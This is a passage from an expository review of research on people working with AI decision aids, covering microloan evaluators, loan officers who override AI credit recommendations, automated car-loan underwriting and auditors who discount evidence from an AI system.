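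*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) reports a fact-checking experiment in which people who saw an AI's probability that a statement was true spent 45 seconds on it, compared with 48 without the AI. They also reported using outside sources for 63% of statements instead of 69%, so part of the time saved came from checking less. Dreyfuss and Hoong's specialists lost nothing by reading less carefully, because the AI had already used everything on the page, but an officer who skims interview notes could miss a fact that should change the decision.

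### The result could reverse when officers know more than the AI

Suppose an officer has interviewed two small-business owners, one with a score of 55% and the other with 95%. Both are about to lose their largest customer, which the AI's scores don't take into account. If this news divides the odds of repayment by three, the first owner's chance of repaying falls from 55% to 29%, and the second's from 95% to 86%. An officer who sees the exact scores and weighs the evidence correctly would deny the first and approve the second, and would get an average of 1.57 of the two decisions right.

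The 50% signal is "yes" for both owners, so it leaves out the information the officer needs to make use of the interview. The officer has the same bad news about each owner and can't tell which one should still be approved despite it. Approving both gives an expected 1.15 correct decisions, and denying both gives 0.85.

*Paternalistic Information Design* (Braghieri, 2026) gives a general condition for when simplifying information can lead a biased person to the best possible outcome. The simplified categories must be "safe", meaning that the person acts correctly despite the bias, and "lossless", meaning that the categories keep all the information that matters for the decision. In Dreyfuss and Hoong's experiment, the 50% signal was lossless because it mattered only whether the score was above or below 50%, but it was not entirely safe because many specialists still overrode it. The signal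 is not lossless for the officer with the interview notes. Simplifying the score might still help an officer who gives the AI far too little weight, if correcting that bias is worth more than the lost detail.

The fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues is closer to this situation, though its participants were members of the public. They could search the web, while the AI, GPT-4o, had no internet access. In the second stage, about 2,000 people judged statements with several kinds of help. Their accuracy was 68.9% without AI, 72.3% with the AI's exact probability, and 72.5% with a signal that had only three levels. The three-level signal neither reduced accuracy nor saved time compared with the exact probability.

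Agarwal and colleagues point out that the fact-checkers in their experiment could add something to the AI's assessment, whereas the loan specialists could not. That may explain the contrast, but the studies also differed in the task, the participants and the signal. The fact-checkers saw one of three probabilities (24%, 57% or 81%) rather than a "yes" or "no". The loan specialists may have improved mainly because "yes" worked as a recommendation, which the fact-checkers did not have.

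The fact-checkers also gave the AI too little weight. Agarwal and colleagues attributed this almost entirely to the fact-checkers' overconfidence in their own information, not to distrust of the AI. If the same is true of loan specialists, evidence that the AI is accurate may do little to change their decisions. They may need a better sense of how often they are wrong, which seeing their results from the ten practice cases evidently did not give them.

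Some lenders probably have knowledge worth using. Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) gave a random half of a large group of lenders a slider for adjusting a machine-generated credit score, and the results were consistent with discretion improving loan decisions. Soft information from meeting a borrower may be one source of any improvement.

Officers who can investigate further may need different categories. A 50% cut-off separates applicants at 48% and 52%, although both are borderline and might deserve another phone call. Yang (2025), in *Algorithmic Advice, Human Review, and Shared Liability*, shows in a theoretical model that when a person can pay for a further review, the best advice may group cases from both sides of the approval line. "Refer" in the mortgage systems could be used to group such cases.

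Simple signals may also teach people less. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) reports that, in a cell-classification task, people's own probability estimates became better calibrated after practice with an AI's original probabilities, but not after practice with a categorical signal. A new loan officer who sees only "above 50%" might never learn to recognise an applicant with a score of 90%.

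Dreyfuss and Hoong were planning experiments in which specialists have interviews that the AI cannot use. The most useful experiment would compare the exact score with the 50% signal on the same applications, with and without the interview. If the simple signal's advantage shrinks or reverses when specialists have the interview, lenders should keep the exact score for applications with interviews.

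## Microloan evaluators who see the algorithm's reasons

Dreyfuss and Hoong's loan specialists had no information that the AI lacked, so overruling it made their decisions less accurate on average. In two papers on microloans, which are small loans often made to people with little credit history, evaluators did better than an accurate algorithm by overruling it in a few well-chosen cases. Seeing the algorithm's reasons helped them do this, but only when they also had plenty of information about the borrower.

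### Two papers that may share a company

*1 + 1 > 2?* (Lu and Zhang, 2025) reports a two-stage field experiment with a large Asian microloan company. The experiment varied how much borrower information evaluators received, whether they worked with the machine, and whether they saw an explanation of its output. The main result concerns the default rate, the share of approved loans that borrowers fail to repay.

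In *The Power of Disagreement*, Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025) used four conditions, giving evaluators either limited or rich information about each applicant and either showing them the algorithm's reasons or not. The evaluators first decided alone, then received the algorithm's recommendation and made a final decision. According to Tian Lu's research page, *To Rehumanize A Dehumanized Process*, the team counted correct approvals and denials, and compared the final decisions with those the evaluators or the algorithm would have made alone.

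The papers share two authors, a Chinese research grant and very similar conditions. They likely also share a company or data set, but this is not established because Wang and colleagues do not name their company in the abstract. Counting the papers as two independent confirmations of the same result would be unwise.

The abstracts and Lu's summaries give the direction of the main effects, but no sample sizes, default rates or effect sizes. They support conclusions about when people improve on an algorithm's decisions, but a lender can't use them to estimate how many defaults it would avoid.

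### More information helped only together with explanations

Lu and Zhang found that evaluators added nothing to the machine's decisions when they had either explanations or a large volume of information, but not both. Evaluators who had both significantly reduced the default rate compared with the machine deciding alone.

Lu and Zhang based the conditions on dual-process theory, which distinguishes fast, intuitive thinking from slow, deliberate thinking. They conclude that having both a full file and an explanation prompted evaluators to rethink the case. The explanation drew their attention to some details, and by connecting these with others that had been overlooked, they could correct the machine's mistake.

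Suppose the explanation for a rejection highlights that the applicant moved house two months ago. An evaluator with a long file might notice that the applicant also started a better-paid job in the new town, and conclude that the move is a good sign. An evaluator with a short file sees the move but has no other details to help interpret it. An evaluator with the long file but no explanation could find the new job, but has no particular reason to look for it among dozens of other details.

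The rethinking also narrowed gender gaps. In a separate study of microloan decisions, described on Lu's research page, Hu, Huang and colleagues found that evaluators favoured female applicants, partly because they preferred women and partly because of their beliefs about who repays. In their simulations, removing either bias made lending fairer and more profitable. If Lu and Zhang's evaluators also favoured women, rethinking may have made them rely less on the applicant's sex and more on the file, but the abstract does not report which sex the original gap favoured.

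### Overrides helped when they were rare and well aimed

Wang and colleagues found that the evaluators and the algorithm together made better decisions than either did alone. This was true in all four conditions, according to the journal editors' *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*. The comparison with the evaluators alone may slightly overstate the benefit of collaboration, because people who know that advice is coming may try less hard on their first decision. The comparison with the algorithm alone doesn't have this problem.

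An evaluator who never disagrees with an algorithm can't improve on it, but frequent disagreement is risky when the algorithm is usually right. Suppose it is right about 90 of 100 applications. An evaluator who overrides it eight times, and is right to do so in six of them, raises the number of correct decisions to 94. One who overrides it 30 times corrects eight of its ten mistakes but also reverses 22 correct recommendations, and ends up with 76. In a yes-or-no decision, overrides improve accuracy only if more than half of them correct a mistake.

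The experiment showed a similar pattern. Disagreement had a sizable but non-linear effect on the value of working together. Lu told Arizona State University that too much disagreement made decisions worse (*Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, 2026). The gains came from a fairly small set of cases in which evaluators corrected the algorithm's mistakes.

Algorithm self-contradiction, Wang and colleagues' term for when the reasons behind a recommendation don't fit together, helped evaluators find those cases. For example, an algorithm might recommend rejecting a shopkeeper and give "no borrowing record" as a reason against the loan, but list "repaid three earlier loans" as a reason for it. They can't both be true, so the evaluator knows what to check and may find that the earlier loans were under a different phone number. Evaluators disagreed with the algorithm more often when it contradicted itself,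 and those disagreements were more likely to be right.

Simply judging applications differently from the algorithm led to more disagreement but did not improve the joint decisions. This weakens a common argument for keeping a person in the process, that people and machines will correct each other because they think differently. Thinking differently produces both good and bad overrides, and the evaluator still needs a way to tell them apart.

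The evidence for this mechanism is less direct than the evidence on showing reasons. The researchers controlled whether evaluators saw the reasons, but contradictions presumably arose from the applications themselves. Applications that produce conflicting reasons may also be harder for the algorithm to judge. If so, more overrides would be correct in these cases even if evaluators had noticed only that the application was unusual. Planting contradictions in a random selection of explanations would test whether people respond to the contradiction itself, and show how often a harmless one leads them to reject good advice.

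### Reasons made things worse when information was limited

Showing the algorithm's reasons increased the value of collaboration when evaluators had rich information but reduced it when they had little. In the interview, Lu said that showing reasons hardly changed how often evaluators disagreed, but made their overrides more selective and effective. This probably describes the rich-information condition better, since more effective overrides should not have reduced the value of collaboration when evaluators had little information.

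A likely explanation is that an evaluator with a short file can see that something is odd but can't find out what, though the published summaries report no test of this. The algorithm's reasons may then lead the evaluator to guess, or to accept a recommendation they would otherwise have questioned. A lender that adds explanations to a screen showing only income, age and loan amount could therefore get worse decisions than with the recommendation alone.

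The two papers agree that explanations work best with rich information. In Lu and Zhang's experiment, evaluators improved on the algorithm only when they had both, whereas in Wang and colleagues' experiment they improved on it in every condition. The outcome measures may explain this difference. If evaluators mainly approved good applicants whom the algorithm had rejected, the number of correct decisions would rise while the default rate barely changed.

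### Which errors fell

A wrongful approval is a loan to someone who then defaults, which costs the lender the money it lent. A wrongful rejection turns away someone who would have repaid, so the lender loses the interest it would have earned, and the applicant may have to go without a loan or borrow on worse terms.

The default rate covers only approved loans, so it can give a poor picture of wrongful rejections. Suppose 80 of 100 applicants would repay. The algorithm alone approves 80 people, eight of whom default. A cautious evaluator turns away ten of those 80, including four of the future defaulters. Another evaluator leaves the algorithm's approvals alone and rescues five good applicants it had rejected:

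| | Algorithm alone | Cautious evaluator | Evaluator who rescues good applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans approved | 80 | 70 | 85 |
| Wrongful approvals | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| Wrongful rejections | 8 | 14 | 3 |
| Default rate | 10.0% | 5.7% | 9.4% |
| Correct decisions | 84 | 82 | 89 |

The cautious evaluator nearly halves the default rate but makes more mistakes than the algorithm. Lu and Zhang's evaluators probably did not reduce defaults through caution alone, because the paper also reports more accurate predictions. The lower default rate by itself would not rule out that explanation.

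Wrongful rejections fell in Wang and colleagues' experiment. Lu told Arizona State University that risky approvals did not increase significantly, and that the gains came from corrections in particular cases, not from a general change in how easily evaluators approved loans. According to Lu's research page, the joint decisions improved both correct approvals and correct denials, which suggests that wrongful approvals fell too. The fall in wrongful rejections is the safer conclusion, because "no significant increase" could include a small increase that the experiment couldn't detect.

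Lu describes the fall in wrongful rejections as a gain in fairness, since rejection harms people who deserved a loan. This is a reasonable use of the word, but it differs from fairness between groups. A lender could wrongly reject fewer applicants overall, and most of those it still wrongly rejects could be women or people from one region.

Wrongful rejections are also hard to count, because a lender normally never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. Researchers can get around this by having the lender temporarily approve everyone in the sample, or by using old loans with known outcomes. Old loans include only approved applicants, so they can miss the kinds of applicant the lender has always rejected.

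### When extra effort is worth making

Reading a long file and checking it against an explanation almost certainly takes more effort than accepting a recommendation. If Lu and Zhang's company had chosen the condition with the lowest workload, it would probably have rejected the one in which evaluators helped most. This is an inference from the task, since the abstracts report no workload ratings. It fits the experiment by Irons and colleagues, where people using the aid with the lowest workload rating also accepted wrong statements most often.

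Reading an explanation can also be wasted effort. Fraud analysts spent longer on each purchase when they had an explanation, but did not make better decisions. For microloan evaluators, reading an explanation seems to have been useful only when it led to a fact that could change the decision. A NASA-TLX score for mental demand would be high whether or not the effort was useful.

The extra effort can pay for itself by preventing only a few losses. If an evaluator's time costs $18 an hour, spending one more minute on each of 1,000 applications costs $300, which preventing one total loss on a $300 loan would cover. The calculation is less favourable if evaluators have a fixed number of hours, because time spent on clear applications then leaves less for doubtful ones.

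In *From Signal to Noise*, another study on Lu's research page, 59 professional evaluators assessed 1,000 microloan applications, and the researchers varied the share written with a language model's help from 0% to 75%. At 15–30%, evaluators approved more qualified borrowers and defaults did not change, perhaps because the model helped good applicants explain themselves. At 60–75%, the applications sounded too similar to tell apart. Evaluators put in less effort and became more reluctant to approve, which worsened the loan portfolio and reduced access to credit. If most applicants now write with the same few models, long applications may be less useful to evaluators than they were in Lu and Zhang's experiment.

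Evaluators' effort also depends on what they think their job is. In a microloan experiment, Lu, Ware and colleagues used a nudge that presented the evaluator, not the AI, as the main authority. Evaluators who received it processed information more deeply, used the AI's recommendations more selectively and felt more responsible, without a greater cognitive burden. In a second experiment, the group encouraged evaluators to take the borrower's perspective and consider their circumstances, which led to more careful deliberation and more accurate decisions. These results suggest that some of the useful effort adds little burden, since people who feel responsible may direct their attention differently rather than concentrate harder.

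In a field experiment on purchasing at a Chinese environmental technology firm, buyers who received AI recommendations directly made less effort and relied on the recommendations too much, which raised costs. When only their managers saw the recommendations, the buyers tried harder, partly because they knew someone could check their work.

### Why reasons might help here and not in fraud review

No experiment has compared microloan evaluators with fraud analysts directly, so any explanation of the difference is conjecture. The amount of information probably does not explain it, because the fraud analysts had detailed records of each purchase, so their situation was closer to the rich-information condition than to the limited one.

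The type of explanation may not have differed much either. Lu describes the microloan reasons as the algorithm's key signals and highlighted factors, which sound similar to the fraud analysts' feature lists. Lu and Zhang also cite an introduction to the Shapley value, on which SHAP is based. This is only a hint about their method, but it doesn't support the idea that the microloan evaluators had a better kind of explanation.

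The selection of cases seems more important. The fraud analysts mostly saw purchases about which the model was unsure. Such cases usually have some reasons on each side, so mixed reasons don't single out the model's mistakes. The microloan algorithm was highly accurate, and conflicting reasons may have been unusual enough to serve as a warning. If this is right, explanations should help most when a model is usually right and its mistakes look different from its successes.

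The microloan evaluators also received a recommendation, while the fraud analysts received a score. A list of reasons can clearly conflict with "reject", but it is hard to say which reasons would conflict with a score of 560 out of 1,000. The evaluators in Wang and colleagues' experiment had already made their own decision, so they knew at once when the algorithm's recommendation differed from theirs and could use the reasons to find out why, whereas the fraud analysts saw the score and the explanation from the start.

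Seeing an algorithm's reasons may also help people judge whether they have information that it lacks. The editors' introduction describes three demand-forecasting experiments by Balakrishnan and colleagues, in which people tended to give an algorithm's advice the same weight whether or not they had useful private information. So they followed it too closely when they had such information and not closely enough when they didn't. Telling them which inputs the algorithm used reduced this error. A microloan evaluator who sees that the algorithm didn't use an applicant's new job as an input has a good reason to give the job some weight.

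Some of the contrast could also be due to chance, since the fraud experiments were too small to rule out a modest benefit from explanations.

Time could also matter. The fraud analysts spent less than a minute on an average purchase, which is enough to read six features but hardly enough to investigate a contradiction between two of them. Microloan evaluators may have had longer, though the published summaries give no review times. Even evaluators with enough time may be too tired to use it well. *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, a study of small-business lending, finds that loan officers add less profit beyond the AI's recommendations when they are mentally fatigued.

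## Fatigue and distrust among loan officers who can override the AI

Microloan evaluators improved on an accurate algorithm mainly in the few cases where contradictory reasons helped them spot its mistakes. Loan officers at a small-business lender in China overrule their AI far more freely, after talking to the borrower for about half an hour. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng, Dou and Shao, 2026) uses the lender's records to estimate when these officers earned the lender more than the AI's recommendations would have, and when they cost it money.

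### Bringing officers back

The lender, based in Zhejiang province, has tried three ways of deciding on loans. Loan officers made the decisions until 2020, and an AI system made them alone from 2021. In mid-2023 the company brought officers back, partly because regulators had capped its interest rate at 24%, so it could no longer charge the riskiest borrowers enough to cover their risk. The company also wanted to lend to a wider range of small businesses, for which soft information was likely to matter more.

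A customer officer first collects the applicant's paperwork. The AI then analyses more than 20,000 variables and recommends approval or rejection. In either case, it also suggests a loan amount, an interest rate and a term. The company randomly assigns the application to a loan officer, who meets the applicant and the customer officer online, sets the final terms and writes down the reasons.

The study covers 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024. The AI had recommended rejecting 61% of them. On average, officers lent 161,846 yuan (about $22,000), 27% more than the 126,947 yuan the AI suggested. The average loan term was 25 months instead of the suggested 17, and the average interest rate was 14.5% instead of 18.2%.

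### Measuring what an officer adds

Chen and colleagues calculated how much profit the officer added to each loan. They subtracted the estimated profit on the AI's terms from the actual profit, then divided the difference by the amount the borrower drew. In their example, the AI recommended a credit limit of 100,000 yuan at 15.8%, and the officer approved 200,000 at 13.8%. The borrower drew 100,000, and the company made 5,933. They assume that on the AI's terms the borrower would have drawn 50,000 and the company would have made 3,491. The officer therefore added 2,442 yuan, or 2.44% of the amount drawn.

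The AI's smaller loan would have earned more per yuan, 7.0% against 5.9%. The officer's loan is counted as more profitable because the calculation assumes no profit on the 50,000 yuan the AI would have held back. That assumption is reasonable if the company has money to spare, but less so if it could have lent the money to someone else. In separate statistical models, the difference in credit limits explained 37% of the variation in what officers added, while the difference in interest rates explained only 4%.

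Officers raised the average profit per loan from 12,109 yuan to 13,153, a gain that averaged 0.21 percentage points as a share of the amount lent. Their effect varied widely between loans, with a standard deviation of 6.16 percentage points, and they reduced the profit on about 43% of loans.

The estimate also assumes that each borrower would have repaid, or fallen behind, in the same way on the AI's terms. Miao Liu calls this the most troubling assumption in a discussion of *The Value of Man in AI + Man*. If a borrower fell behind because the officer lent too much, the estimate assumes that the borrower would also have fallen behind on the AI's smaller loan.

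The problem is worse for the 61% of loans that the AI would have rejected. Chen and colleagues assume that the company would have lent this money to somebody else at the previous month's average interest rate. But their calculation uses the real borrower's repayment record for this hypothetical borrower, so the AI gets little credit for spotting a bad risk.

Few borrowers in the sample ultimately failed to repay their principal, but about 16% of the loans met the company's definition of default, a payment about ten or more days late. Chen and colleagues got mostly similar results when they excluded these loans. This is only partly reassuring, because the exclusion also removes any defaults that an officer's generosity may have caused.

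### What went with better and worse decisions

Nobody measured soft information, fatigue or distrust directly. Chen and colleagues used signs of them in the company's records, and compared loans that had each sign with loans that didn't, adjusting for the month, the borrower's industry and the officer. The last three columns show the difference in what officers added, in percentage points of the amount lent:

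| Sign in the records | Share of loans | All of 2024 | January–June | July–December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Soft information** | | | | |
| Long comment by the officer | 25% | +0.37 | +0.26 | +0.48 |
| Comment on business prospects | 14% | +0.22 | +0.02 | +0.47 |
| Comment on family support | 13% | +0.46 | +0.20 | +0.79 |
| Lawsuit or odd cash flow explained | 15% | +0.44 | +0.40 | +0.48 |
| Referral by a client or acquaintance | 34% | +0.22 | +0.27 | +0.15 |
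| **Conflicts of interest** | | | | |
| Officer and borrower from the same province | 5% | −1.00 | −1.57 | −0.31 |
| Customer officer in a remote area | 13% | −0.60 | −0.88 | −0.20 |
| Officer behind colleagues in approvals | 41% | −0.70 | −0.60 | −0.94 |
| **Algorithm aversion** | | | | |
| Borrower has loans from other lenders | 38% | −1.47 | −1.32 | −1.72 |
| Officer requests documents the AI has processed | 18% | −0.48 | −0.35 | −0.74 |
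| **Mental fatigue** | | | | |
| Approval in a peak hour | 26% | −0.23 | 0.00 | −0.60 |
| Approval around a public holiday | 5% | −0.39 | −0.22 | −0.85 |

All the full-year differences are statistically significant, but several of the half-year ones are not. Chen and colleagues report that aversion and fatigue reduced what officers added by 3.8% to 23.8% of a standard deviation, or 0.23 to 1.47 percentage points. On a loan of 100,000 yuan, that is roughly 230 to 1,470 yuan. Fatigue accounts only for reductions of up to 0.39 points.

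A model that included all twelve signs, along with month, industry and officer, explained only 3% of the variation. The signs may help a lender decide where to look for problems, but they can't predict whether an officer will improve a particular loan.

The soft-information results are consistent with interviews being useful. One officer noted that a borrower's two daughters had little debt and were willing to support the business, which the AI could not easily have known. But officers have to justify their decisions, so an officer who has already decided to overrule a rejection has a good reason to write down encouraging facts.

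The sample also contains only approved loans, because Chinese privacy law bars the company from keeping information about rejected applicants. If an officer rejects a borrower after hearing that the daughters have refused to help, that useful conversation is missing from the data. Chen and colleagues say that officers rarely reject applicants whom the AI approves, and that rejections on which the officer and the AI agree don't affect the comparison. Liu accepts this for the average, but expects the missing cases to exaggerate the benefit of soft information, since officers may approve only when what they hear is favourable. Liu suggests counting how often officers reject applicants whom the AI approved. If they reject fewer than 5% of them, the concern is small, but at 20–30% the results would need much stronger caveats.

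### Is it fatigue?

Officers approve the most loans during the peak hours of 10 to 11 in the morning and 4 to 5 in the afternoon. If they added 0.21 points on average, and 0.23 points less in peak hours than at other times, they added about 0.27 points outside peak hours and 0.04 within them. By the same rough calculation, they lost the company about 0.16 points around holidays.

Busy officers may be changing the AI's recommended terms less, which would be a problem of too little independent judgment, since an officer who copied the terms exactly would add nothing. They may instead be changing the terms just as much but more carelessly, which would be a problem of too many bad overrides. The published results don't distinguish between these explanations.

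Random assignment prevents officers from choosing easy cases, but it doesn't randomise the time of day when they approve each loan. Borrowers who apply at busy times may differ from others, and officers may leave certain kinds of loan for late afternoon. Comparing two sets of terms for the same borrower removes some of these differences, but it doesn't help if the AI is harder to improve on for some borrowers than for others.

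The hours are also an odd measure of tiredness. Officers start at eight, only two hours before the first peak begins. The holiday measure includes the morning after a public holiday, when an officer should be rested, if perhaps distracted. Time pressure seems at least as good an explanation as fatigue. The company could have measured time pressure with the NASA-TLX and asked officers separately how tired they were.

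Evidence from another bank is consistent with this. *Quantifying the cost of decision fatigue* (Baer and Schnall, 2021) examined 26,501 decisions by 30 credit officers on whether to ease business customers' repayment terms. The bank's algorithm had already processed the straightforward requests, leaving officers with an average of 46 difficult ones a day. For a typical request, the chance of approval was 36% before 11 a.m. and about four percentage points lower between noon and 2 p.m. It recovered in the afternoon and fell again after 5 p.m.

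Baer and Schnall interpret the dips in approvals as tired officers falling back on rejection, the easier choice. But neither of the Chinese lender's peak hours was a bad time at this bank. Approvals were normal from 4 to 5 p.m., and 10 to 11 a.m. was part of the period used as a benchmark for fresh officers. If both sets of results are right, the Chinese officers were probably affected by how busy those hours were, not by fatigue that had built up over the day.

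Baer and Schnall put the cost of the dips in approvals at $509,023 in one month. They estimated that officers would have approved 569 more requests at early-morning rates, leading to 32 more repaid loans. Half of all balances were below $3,570, so a few large loans probably account for most of the money, and another month could look very different. They also couldn't see when officers took breaks.

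A better test would compare people at the same hour who have been working for different lengths of time. Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025) did this in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, which studied nurses on a Swedish medical advice line where the morning and afternoon shifts overlap. The researchers did not use time of day to measure fatigue because the mix of patients changes over the day. Nurses who had worked longer did not give more urgent ratings or fall back more often on their usual rating. The data were more than 22 times as likely if fatigue had no effect as if it had the predicted effect.

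The finding about nurses doesn't rule out fatigue among loan officers, but the Chinese lender could run a similar test. It already assigns applications at random and records when officers approve them, so it could compare two officers at 4:30 p.m., one finishing their second interview since a break and the other their sixth.

The fatigue results also depend on how Chen and colleagues treat loan size. When they assumed that borrowers would draw the same amount whatever their credit limit, as long as the AI's limit allowed it, both effects shrank and were no longer statistically significant. They have some reason to consider this assumption unrealistic, since borrowers with higher limits did draw more. But both effects also disappeared when they predicted the actual profit on each loan from the estimated AI profit. The evidence that busy officers chose worse borrowers is therefore weak, and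 the officers may just have raised credit limits by less.

### Distrust or difficult loans

The largest effect in the table is for borrowers who already had loans elsewhere. A rough calculation like the one for peak hours suggests that officers added about 0.8 points when the borrower had no other loans and lost about 0.7 points when the borrower did. This effect remained significant in every alternative analysis.

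Chen and colleagues treat officers' repeated changes to the terms of complicated loans as a sign of algorithm aversion. They argue that these officers underrate the AI, since it is better at analysing complicated debts and the officer's screen tags these loans. But an officer could think highly of the AI and still misjudge a complicated loan. The evidence supports giving the AI more influence over the decision when a borrower has several debts, whether or not distrust is the reason officers do badly.

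Requests for documents are also an ambiguous sign of distrust. An officer who asks for a business licence that the AI has already processed may distrust the AI or want to check that the licence is genuine. Officers asked for documents less often when the borrower came with a referral, so the requests look like ordinary caution with strangers. Once the model included all twelve signs, the effect of these requests fell from 0.48 points to 0.20 and was no longer significant.

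Some distrust certainly exists at the company. One officer told the researchers that after more than ten years in the job, "we have better judgement than the model." Chen and colleagues mention that officers may also change terms to show that the company still needs them. Researchers can't separate distrust from error using the company's records, but they could with an experiment like those on auditors.

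### Paying for quality as well as quantity

The loan department had long treated the number of approvals as an important target. To create peer pressure, the company put a large screen in the meeting room that shows each officer's progress in real time. When officers were behind their colleagues' pace from the week before, they added 0.70 points less than at other times, about three times the effect of a peak hour. This result held in every alternative analysis, so it is better evidence than either measure of fatigue that pressure at work harms decisions. However, an officer may fall behind because of a run of difficult cases, in which case the screen isn't the only cause of the drop.

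The other two signs of conflicts of interest involve personal ties and weak supervision. Officers may be lenient with borrowers from their own province. They are also supposed to visit customer officers to check that applications are honest, but they may visit remote areas less often.

On 1 July 2024 the company began basing half of each officer's evaluation on the number of loans they approved and half on the default rate of their approvals over the previous 12 months. In the second half of the year, personal ties and remote locations did much less harm, and comments about family support were associated with larger gains. These results suggest that officers took more care, as the company had wanted.

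Over the same period, the effect of peak hours went from nothing to −0.60 points, and both signs of aversion became more harmful, as did falling behind colleagues. The holiday effect also grew, but that change could be due to chance. Chen and colleagues suggest that decisions become more tiring when quality counts. An officer who prepares carefully for each interview also has more to lose from having too many in an hour than one who was already rushing.

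Caution could produce the same result without fatigue. Officers who are evaluated on defaults have a reason to keep credit limits low when they don't have time to look closely. Because the profit measure tends to reward larger loans, these low limits would appear as a loss even if they were sensible.

The new policy may not have caused the changes. It applied to every officer at once, so there was no comparison group, and the company separated its lending and sales departments around the same time. The analysis also had to exclude loans with drawings that had not yet come due, which probably removed more loans from the second half of the year. A lender that wants to copy the policy should introduce it for some officers first, and limit the number of interviews per hour for a random half of them.

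### When the machine decides alone

*Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) reports the observed earnings of an automated system, whereas Chen and colleagues had to estimate what the AI would have earned. A large American car lender randomly divided applications between human underwriters and the automated system. The system's loans were 10.2% more profitable than the underwriters' and had a 6.8% lower default rate.

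According to Jansen and colleagues, about two million applications led to some 140,000 loans. Loans underwritten by humans earned a profit of 26.4% of the amount lent, and those underwritten by the machine earned 2.7 percentage points more. The machine's loans had interest rates 0.44 points higher and a default rate 1.6 points lower. About 40% of the loans were still running, so the profit figures are partly forecasts, but the profit gap was similar (2.5 points) among the roughly 19,000 loans whose full term had passed.

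The gap was largest for risky and complex loans, meaning those whose outcome was hardest to predict. In the study's online appendix, the machine led by 5.3 points for borrowers with low credit scores and high debts relative to income. Jansen and colleagues describe people and the machine as performing similarly on low-risk, simple loans, but in the appendix the machine still led by 2.6 points among borrowers with high scores and low debts.

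The machine used a regression equation, which is simple by today's standards. Part of its advantage may have come from having no incentive to win business. The lender competed for loans, and it charged risky borrowers a higher rate if they wanted more than 125% of the car's value. Human underwriters approved suspiciously many loans just below that limit. On these loans, the machine's lead in profit grew to 7.5 points.

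In a discussion of *Rise of the Machines*, Indarte (2021) points out that underwriters earned an average of about $41 per contract, plus quarterly pay that depended on how their loans performed. She asks whether complex loans are easier to manipulate, in which case the complexity result would be another effect of incentives. The findings on Chinese borrowers with several debts are similarly hard to interpret, because officers may have lacked ability, trust in the machine or the right incentives.

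The American experiment compared underwriters working without a machine's recommendation with a machine working alone. The applications came through car dealerships, so the underwriters probably learned little that was not on the form. For both reasons, the experiment doesn't show that the Chinese lender should remove its officers. Indarte says algorithms might do worse in small-business lending, where soft information matters more.

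The experiment also took place in fairly stable times. Khoei (2025), in *When Models Fail*, compared American car loans just above and below credit scores at which lenders switched to more automation. Before the COVID-19 pandemic, automated and human decisions led to similar default rates. Afterwards the automated loans did worse, apparently because underwriters reduced loan sizes and anticipated layoffs while the models still relied on old data. Lenders that used both methods sent only slightly more applications to people, because their underwriters had little spare time. A bank that wants people to step in when its model fails therefore has to employ more underwriters than it needs in a normal month.

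### Letting lenders adjust the score

An experiment run from 2018 to 2019 comes closer to the Chinese arrangement, because people started from a machine's recommendation. Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, studied 428 suppliers that lend to business customers by letting them pay later. All of them could see a recommended credit limit for each customer, based on a neural network's score. A random half could also raise or lower the limit with a slider, and were invited to use their private information when doing so.

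Suppliers with the slider moved 18% further from the recommendations than suppliers without it. They made many small cuts and a few large increases, without lending more in total. Their customers' payment behaviour and credit scores then improved more than those of the other suppliers' customers. Suppliers without the slider could often depart from the recommendations too, so the comparison is between more and less freedom.

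Adding the suppliers' knowledge to the machine's score detectably reduced credit risk only for customers that were private companies with neither public accounts nor a social media presence. This result reflects the technology of 2018. A language model can now read a company's website or an interview transcript, so it may be able to pick up some of what officers once learned only by talking to borrowers. It is not yet known whether it would judge the daughters' promise of support as well as an experienced officer would.

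When several suppliers competed for a customer, those with the slider took worse credit risks but gained more future orders. Costello and colleagues suggest that people weighed sales against risk, while the model had learned only to predict late payment. These overrides would count as mistakes in an evaluation based on default rates, as half of the Chinese lender's was, even if the extra sales more than covered the losses.

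## Auditors who discount evidence from an AI system

Auditors judge estimates that may never have a clear right answer, whereas a lender that overrules its AI usually finds out within a few years whether the borrower repaid. A bank, for example, must estimate how much it will lose on its loans, and a low estimate makes its profit look higher. An outside auditor checks how management reached the figure and often asks a specialist at the audit firm for a second estimate. If the two estimates disagree, the auditor decides how much of the gap to propose as an adjustment to the accounts. The larger the adjustment, the more the auditor is relying on the specialist's estimate rather than management's.

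Audit firms want AI systems to do some of this specialist work. Several experiments have tested whether auditors give a system's evidence the same weight as a person's.

### The same evidence led to smaller adjustments

*Man Versus Machine* (Commerford, Dennis and colleagues, 2022) found that auditors proposed smaller adjustments to management's estimates when the evidence contradicting them came from the audit firm's AI system than when it came from a human specialist. The difference was largest when management had based its estimates on relatively objective inputs. An earlier version of the paper, *Complex Estimates and Auditor Reliance on Artificial Intelligence*, gives the design and numbers.

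The participants were 170 audit seniors from the four largest accounting firms (the Big 4), with an average of four years of experience. Each played the auditor in charge of a fictional bank's audit. The bank's allowance for loan losses depended on the value of the property borrowers had pledged, and many of the valuations were out of date. To update them, the audit firm had considered three property price indices, while management had considered only the two most aggressive. The firm's evidence suggested that management's figures overstated profit by $28 million.

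Half the participants read that this evidence came from in-house specialists, and the other half read that it came from an AI system called Amadeus. In both versions, the firm described the source as reasonably accurate and approved it as audit evidence. The researchers also varied whether management had updated the property values by applying market data uniformly or by relying on the judgment of loan officers and credit analysts.

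These are the average adjustments, with their share of the $28 million:

| Management's method | Human specialist | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Staff judgment | $22.1 million (79%) | $19.9 million (71%) |
| Market data | $19.8 million (71%) | $11.2 million (40%) |

When management used market data, auditors proposed $8.6 million less if the evidence came from the AI. When management used staff judgment, the gap was $2.2 million and could be due to chance. But management's figures were no less open to bias when they were based on market data, since swapping one index for another could change the value of every property.

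Auditors rated management's evidence more highly when it came from market data, whether or not the contradicting evidence came from the AI. The higher rating clearly reduced their adjustments only when the contradicting evidence did come from the AI. The AI label therefore seems to have changed how auditors used management's evidence rather than how highly they rated it.

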